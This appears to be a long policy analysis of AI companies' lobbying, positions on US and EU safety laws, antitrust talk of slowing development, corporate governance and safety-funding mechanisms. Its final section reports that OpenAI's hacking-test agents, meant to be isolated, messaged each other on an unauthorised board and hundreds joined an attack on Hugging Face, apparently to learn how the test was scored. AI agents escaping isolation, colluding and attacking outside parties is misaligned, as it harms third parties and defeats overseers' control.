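White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that such figures mean very little. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. She makes the same criticism of the AI super PACs, which won the races they were expected to win, but whose money in competitive races went mostly to candidates who lost.

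White is right that a win rate is a bad measure of influence when a group can raise it by giving small sums to candidates who don't need them. But spending on safe seats isn't necessarily wasted, because the winner may stay in Congress for decades and remember who helped. A better test of the strategy would be whether members who received this help later vote differently on AI from similar members who didn't, but it is too early to know.

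White also argues that these groups get much of their power from politicians' fear of them, and that losing so publicly has made them less frightening. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. Its donors could easily replace what it spent, because investors value OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion, and $100 million is about 0.01% of that.

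## What AI companies asked for on particular safety laws

Spending totals don't show what a company wanted from lawmakers. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, as POGO notes, and a company could be lobbying for or against any of them. Letters, public statements and leaked drafts are more informative, because readers can compare them with the text of a law.

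A company can oppose a bill outright, ask for changes that weaken it, support it as written, or ask Congress to replace state laws with a weaker federal one. A company that wants a weaker federal law can truthfully say that it supports regulation, so that statement by itself doesn't show whether it supports a particular bill. In the table, a dash means no clear public position.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Outcome |
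|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for weaker text, then gave it qualified support | Opposed it | Governor vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Had already asked for relief from state laws | Opposed the ban | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | Senate removed it |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign | Voluntary code |
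| California's SB 53 (2025) | Asked for federal or EU compliance to count instead | Supported it | Called it a positive step | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the weaker final version | Criticised the first version, welcomed the final one | – | Became law |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Supports it | Circulated a weaker draft of its own | – | Not passed |

### The California bill that failed

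State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Early versions would also have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a careless company before anything had gone wrong.

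In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted him to drop the agency and have the state punish companies for catastrophes instead of policing their precautions beforehand. Wiener accepted many of these changes in August. The state could then seek penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain.

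OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. It argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI hadn't criticised any of its provisions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI.

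Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But exempting small developers was Wiener's best answer to the charge that safety laws protect big companies. Dropping that exemption to satisfy Newsom's objection would make the law more useful to the leading companies.

### The state laws that passed

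Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law does not require anyone to approve a model before its release, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote.

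Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company had to change little to comply, because it was already publishing most of what the law required. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, which is part of what OpenAI wanted.

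Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that backed SB 53, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had been funding its critics.

New York's RAISE Act lost more of its original content. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the bill too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. But the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, as Alex Bores, its co-author, pointed out.

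Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Companies still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version. Trade groups had also lobbied Hochul, so it is unclear how much Anthropic contributed to the changes through Clark's comments.

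AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a third, in Illinois, and finds that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law also includes the audits that California had dropped. They will start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Europe's code of practice

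The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that gives companies a recognised way to show they are meeting those duties. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. They must also let outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

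OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained that model developers got their own workshops with the code's drafters. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every developer had to assess, but the final code left it off that list. The drafters had to consult the companies to write workable tests, so the workshops alone don't prove that the companies caused the change.

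Signing is weak evidence of enthusiasm for regulation. The AI Act binds Meta too, and the European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden.

### Replacing state laws with a federal one

In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters put this provision in a budget bill because the bill needed only 51 votes in the Senate instead of the usual 60, as R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains.

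Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly supported the ban. Amodei opposed it. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban, which could leave nobody supervising the companies. He proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected pre-emption to return in another form, and it did. Supporters tried and failed to add it to that year's defence bill. An ordinary bill needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Supporters therefore had to offer Democrats something in return, most obviously a federal safety law.

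Companies that had opposed state bills then began asking for federal rules. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require testing, independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires models to pass such evaluations, so OpenAI wasn't simply asking for a weaker version of the state laws. But its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the super PAC network that wants light regulation.

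More than a dozen advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that month asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also urged Congress to let states go further and not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

The main federal proposal in the summer of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require frontier companies to undergo independent safety reviews. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the proposal.

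Anthropic had meanwhile been showing a few congressional offices a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a version last edited on 29 September. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act as introduced:

- Both bills require outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would license them and set standards for their work, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. AI companies could pay the evaluators they chose, as long as payment didn't depend on the result.

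- Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

- Both bills would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

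- Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, AI systems that escape their developers' control, and AI that automates AI research.

Self-certified evaluators would have the same problem as New York's emissions garages. A company could choose whichever evaluator caused it the least trouble, and the people at risk wouldn't be paying the evaluator. Letting the government pick the evaluator or set its fee would help, but Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set any standards for evaluators.

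The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken these thresholds from California law. That is true, but California uses them mainly to define the risks a company must plan for and write about. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government could act, and would add the word "imminent". OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage when they broke into Hugging Face. Under the draft, officials who wanted to block a model after a similar incident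 would have to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length and disputes most of it. Cimino said courts should be able to act as quickly as they do on urgent workplace dangers, while guarding against abuse of the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents don't risk permanent loss of control over the future, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

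Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse after the Pentagon tried to punish it and the government put export controls on its models. But a law could let officials impose a block immediately and protect the company from abuse by requiring a court hearing within days.

Cimino also defended the draft's approach to state powers, which would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserve people's existing right to sue for damages under state common law. Preserving that right counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company trying to escape the cost of accidents would have asked for a cap on liability. Cimino conceded that the wording on pre-emption needed work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise it.

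In December Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the draft, that he hadn't read it and that his team had gone further than it was meant to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico in October, that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." A lobbying team acts for the company even if, as may well be true here, its chief executive hasn't read the draft. The provisions that drew the most criticism would all have made the law less burdensome for Anthropic.

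### The proposals at the end of 2026

By early December, sponsors had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

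No frontier company appears to have taken a public position on the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts. In November, Amodei set out his own principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators based inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. These principles are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the draft his staff had been circulating in September. Anthropic's position on the Act's liability and government evaluator clauses would be a good test of how much it is willing to accept.

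### "Pacing the Frontier" and antitrust law

The phrase "Pacing the Frontier" comes from a petition by employees of several AI companies, not from Anthropic itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 had signed by late July. They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, because competition made it too hard for one company to slow down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

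In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

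The legal difficulty is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a poor defence under the Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding among engineers. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

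Regulators also have reason to be wary of companies that cooperate on safety. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution controls and using a joint research programme as cover. In 1953 the cigarette companies agreed not to compete on health, which would have looked like responsible restraint to anyone who didn't know the purpose.

The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Lawfare discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the arrangement raises little antitrust risk, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraining trade applies to agreements. A binding promise to stop together is riskier, but it is what would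 reassure a company that its rivals will stop too.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) links the exemption to the companies' lobbying in the third quarter. Some senators had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). So the antitrust lobbying concerned joint safety steps of the kind Amodei proposed, at least as the companies described it.

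Andrew Ferguson, the Trump administration's chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and antitrust exemptions, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Some critics of big technology companies agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

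The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could be very profitable. Anthropic spends much of its computing budget on keeping its models ahead of rivals'. If every frontier company agreed to train new models more slowly, each could save billions without losing customers to the others. Customers would get weaker models and probably higher prices. A slowdown might still be worthwhile, but the companies shouldn't make that decision.

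AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives them more room than the debate suggests. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Sharing incident reports or agreeing on a common test is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also includes debate over whether companies need anything beyond current law. If Congress does grant an exemption, it could cover only pauses that a public agency has approved and can end, which should be acceptable to companies that mainly want safety.

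### Does Anthropic want rules that shut out rivals?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge in June 2026, after Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing and a federal power to block dangerous models. Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves.

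Newcomer and Dotan (2026), in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, reply that Anthropic's founders worried about these risks long before they had a market to protect, but concede that the company's stance has been good for business because it helps recruit researchers. Anthropic could be both sincere and self-interested, so its written requests are better evidence than its motives.

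The thresholds are mostly evidence against Sacks's argument. Amodei's June proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It would exempt start-ups below those levels. By contrast, the 2009 tobacco law that Philip Morris supported put the burden on newcomers.

A rival just above the threshold would feel the cost more than Anthropic. If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Even so, a company that can afford to train frontier models would be very unlikely to give up over $10 million.

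Sacks's side has a better argument about open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* counts restrictions on them as the first part of Amodei's plan. These models put pressure on Anthropic's prices, and a regulator would have more reason to block their release because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But that also makes them riskier, and a rule that treated them exactly like other models would ignore the extra risk.

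The leaked draft does not fit Sacks's theory well. A company that wanted to keep competitors off the market would make it easy for the government to block their models, but Anthropic's draft makes it hard to block anyone's. The draft supports the opposite charge, that Anthropic weakens safety rules while praising them in public. The company's record on SB 1047, where it asked for less enforcement before harm occurred, also supports that charge. Its support for SB 53 and its opposition to the ten-year ban count against it. Anthropic seems to favour rules that make companies disclose what they are doing and to resist rules that would let officials stop them.

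Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the harder objection that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI even if it didn't keep start-ups out. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, which suggests that they didn't see the plan mainly as a trap. They may also have wanted to spend less on the race.

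Anthropic's positions on AI regulation and safety have brought it political trouble, which a strategy of regulatory capture is supposed to avoid. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warns that these positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff. Anthropic also told investors that it had supported political groups and expected to continue.

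The warning is serious because the government had already acted against Anthropic twice that year. If the company had only wanted friendly regulators, it could have stayed quiet about safety and given money to the president's inauguration, as Google, Meta and Nvidia did.

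## Charters, foundations, levies and liability as ways to direct the profits

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an unusual legal structure meant to stop investors from deciding everything the company does. If these structures work, a company could spend money on safety even when its shareholders would rather it didn't. Governments could also limit companies' choice by setting a minimum for safety spending, charging a levy or making companies pay for the harm they cause.

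### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors from shareholder lawsuits if they give up profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount on safety. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the three interests, so someone harmed by Claude can't enforce the duty. The company must also report regularly on how it has served the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the company's disclosures for describing effort rather than results.

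Anthropic has five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Holder | Do the shares carry a claim on profits? | What the holder votes on |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
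| Public shareholders, and founders through their ordinary shares | Yes | The other 49.9% of the general vote |
| Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Trustees choose their own successors but must first notify the board's nominating committee, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

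Suppose the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. But they could replace their four directors with people willing to block the release or dismiss the chief executive. The founders' three directors would be outvoted, and the founders' 50.1% share wouldn't help, because it doesn't count in elections for the trust's seats.

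The trust is weaker in practice. One of its four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust can fill only three on its own. One seat was also empty from May 2026 until at least early October, which left the board split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the rules in force before the listing. It also isn't clear that managers must ask the board before releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement.

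The founders can also overrule the trust if employees side with them, according to Mowshowitz. So in a serious dispute, the deciding votes could be cast by employees whose shares would lose value if Anthropic stopped selling a model.

Outsiders have struggled to find out how else someone could override or abolish the trust. The lawyers who designed it for Anthropic described it in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and Anthropic said at the time that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch argued that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. But loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor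 dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The founders' special share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at their company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. So the trust should gain power as founders leave.

There is little evidence that Anthropic's governance structure changes what the company spends. The structure does limit investors, since Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no say in choosing directors. But both also sell Anthropic computing power, which gives them other ways to apply pressure. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, but it evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause training that same month. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety,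 and the trustees' occupations support that view.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own standards. Both powers appear in an agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI would find it hard to drop them quietly.

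On paper, the Foundation is stronger than Anthropic's trust. But many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with no vote on the company's board.

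The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid slowing OpenAI down. If OpenAI is worth about $1 trillion, a delay that reduced its value by 1% would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion. Anthropic's trustees do not have this conflict of interest.

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Even so, a board with full legal power over the company gave way to its staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price. Anthropic's employees now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did then.

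The Foundation's grants are small next to OpenAI's spending. In March 2026 it said it would give at least $1 billion over the following year to disease research, work on the economic effects of AI, community programmes and protection against AI risks. That is about four and a half days of OpenAI's spending at its third-quarter rate, and 0.4% of the value of the Foundation's stake. A month earlier, OpenAI itself had given $7.5 million, roughly what it now spends in 50 minutes, to a fund for outside alignment research run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

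The Foundation can't easily sell a large stake in a private company, so its grants may grow a lot after the company goes public. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, the Foundation would give away $13 billion a year.

### Gifts from Anthropic's listing

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. They own about 240 million ordinary shares each, so the pledges are worth roughly $110 billion at the listing's offer price of $83. Such pledges are usually not legally enforceable. Many employees have also promised shares to charity, and Anthropic matches some of these gifts.

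Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using these shares for lobbying or political donations. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so its shareholders give nothing up until the fund gives something away. Anthropic's directors ultimately decide when that happens.

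The fund may not pay for much safety research. Anthropic keeps that work in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. Its main example of how the fund could be used is helping workers who lose out to AI. An academic who studies the donations of the very rich told Fortune (2026) that AI companies can't be responsible for "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is".

The founders' and employees' personal gifts are more likely to reach AI safety, and could easily be more than the field can absorb. If the founders gave the field 1% of the pledged money, it would receive $1.1 billion, or about $1 million for every person who worked on AI safety in 2025.

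Some people in effective altruism, a movement that has long funded AI safety, worry about which work donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic will fund. These donors probably believe that careful companies should build advanced AI and that technical research can make it safe, so they may pay for more of that research and neglect groups that want to stop the companies altogether. Tax rules also favour research, because donors can deduct gifts to research charities but not gifts to groups that mainly lobby. Researchers may also avoid conclusions that would annoy a likely funder or future employer, even if nobody tells them to.

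Most of the money hasn't been spent, so there is no record to check. Technical research may be the best use for much of it, and donors don't always share their former employer's opinions. But the tobacco industry's research council shows why the worry about industry-linked funding is serious. Donors could reduce the problem by giving grant-makers who own no AI shares several years of funding upfront.

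### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work on the methods behind today's AI. The paper argued that safety research was badly behind and that companies should fund it at a level comparable to their capabilities work.

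By the rough estimate used earlier, raising safety's share of Anthropic's research computing from 6% to a third would cost about $2 billion more per quarter. Any company that does this voluntarily can stop as soon as it falls behind. A law would bind every company at once, and only legislators could undo it.

The obvious objection is that companies would relabel ordinary work as safety. Because so much safety work also improves products, a company could get much of the way to a third without starting any new projects.

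Companies have relabeled expenses to satisfy a similar rule. China gave a large tax cut to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that real research increased, but estimated that about 24% of reported research spending was relabeled from other expenses. Chinese tax officials could at least refer to an established definition of research, whereas AI companies don't agree on who counts as safety staff.

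A stricter definition of safety spending would help. Regulators could count only work that an outside auditor accepts as having no direct commercial purpose, but this would exclude some of the most useful research and discourage companies from building safety into their products. Even genuine safety spending might achieve less than the amount suggests, because companies in Gan's model of an AI race offset some of the added safety by going faster.

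### Pledging a future windfall

A company may promise money more readily if it doesn't expect to pay soon. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign binding contracts to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. One threshold they suggested was annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, or about $1.2 trillion today. Even Nvidia earns only about a quarter of that at its latest quarterly rate.

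The high threshold makes the promise cheap to sign, but it also means the clause would fund no safety work while companies are racing towards the windfall. The clause might still reduce racing if it took much of the winner's prize and every leading company signed, because Gan found that companies race less when that prize is a smaller part of what they stand to gain.

But a company that earned so much would also have the money and influence to escape the contract. It could move profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or persuade whoever was supposed to enforce the clause to accept less.

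OpenAI has already dropped a promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit. Its 2025 restructuring abolished the cap before the nonprofit had received any money from it. The nonprofit got its 26% stake instead, which is valuable now but would be worth much less than the old promise if OpenAI ever earned the kind of profit that O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and won some concessions, which they could do because OpenAI was a charity. They would have less power over an ordinary company's promise.

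### Levies and compulsory insurance

A levy avoids the relabelling problem because the regulator spends the money. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise about $108 million a year at third-quarter rates. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies that test frontier models, has been spending less than that. The companies might pass some of the cost on to customers, but the regulator would still get the money.

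The drug industry's fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, which is good evidence that levies change what a regulator can do. Levies don't directly affect companies' own spending on safety. An AI regulator would depend on a handful of companies for its fees, and might hesitate to shut down one that supplied half its budget. Legislators could reduce that risk by fixing the regulator's budget in law and having the remaining companies cover any shortfall.

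Compulsory insurance gives a private insurer a reason to inspect AI companies and charge the careless ones more, because the insurer expects to pay for their accidents. This has worked for leaking underground fuel tanks. Michigan used to pay for clean-ups from a state fund that charged every tank owner the same, then left owners to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that leaks fell by more than 20% after the switch.

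Insurers had years of data on fuel tanks and could see which were old, but they have almost no data on serious AI accidents. One faulty model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Making insurance compulsory amounts to a ban if nobody will sell it.

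American nuclear reactor owners must buy the private insurance available, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps the industry's liability at about that amount. AI companies might welcome a similar cap, but it gives reactor owners less reason to prevent the very worst accidents. Requiring insurance would also make more difference for a small AI company that couldn't pay its victims than for one as rich as Anthropic.

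### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had supposedly isolated them from one another, but METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

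California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case will test whether an AI company pays when it harms people who never bought its product. In the worked example at the start, liability to outsiders made a safety measure more valuable to a company, especially one with little money.

This break-in did little damage, and OpenAI spends about $230 million a day, so a court order to pay only for repairs would hardly affect the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. For example, if one break-in in a thousand would cause $50 billion of harm, a company would pay an extra $50 million for each break-in. Judges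 would struggle to estimate that probability, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to punish companies for accidents that didn't happen.

A heavy penalty could also make companies more secretive. If California can use METR's published report to win a large sum, other companies may keep outside investigators away, much as cigarette companies' lawyers discouraged research that smokers could use in court. Courts and legislators could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that report an incident promptly and increasing them sharply for companies that conceal one.
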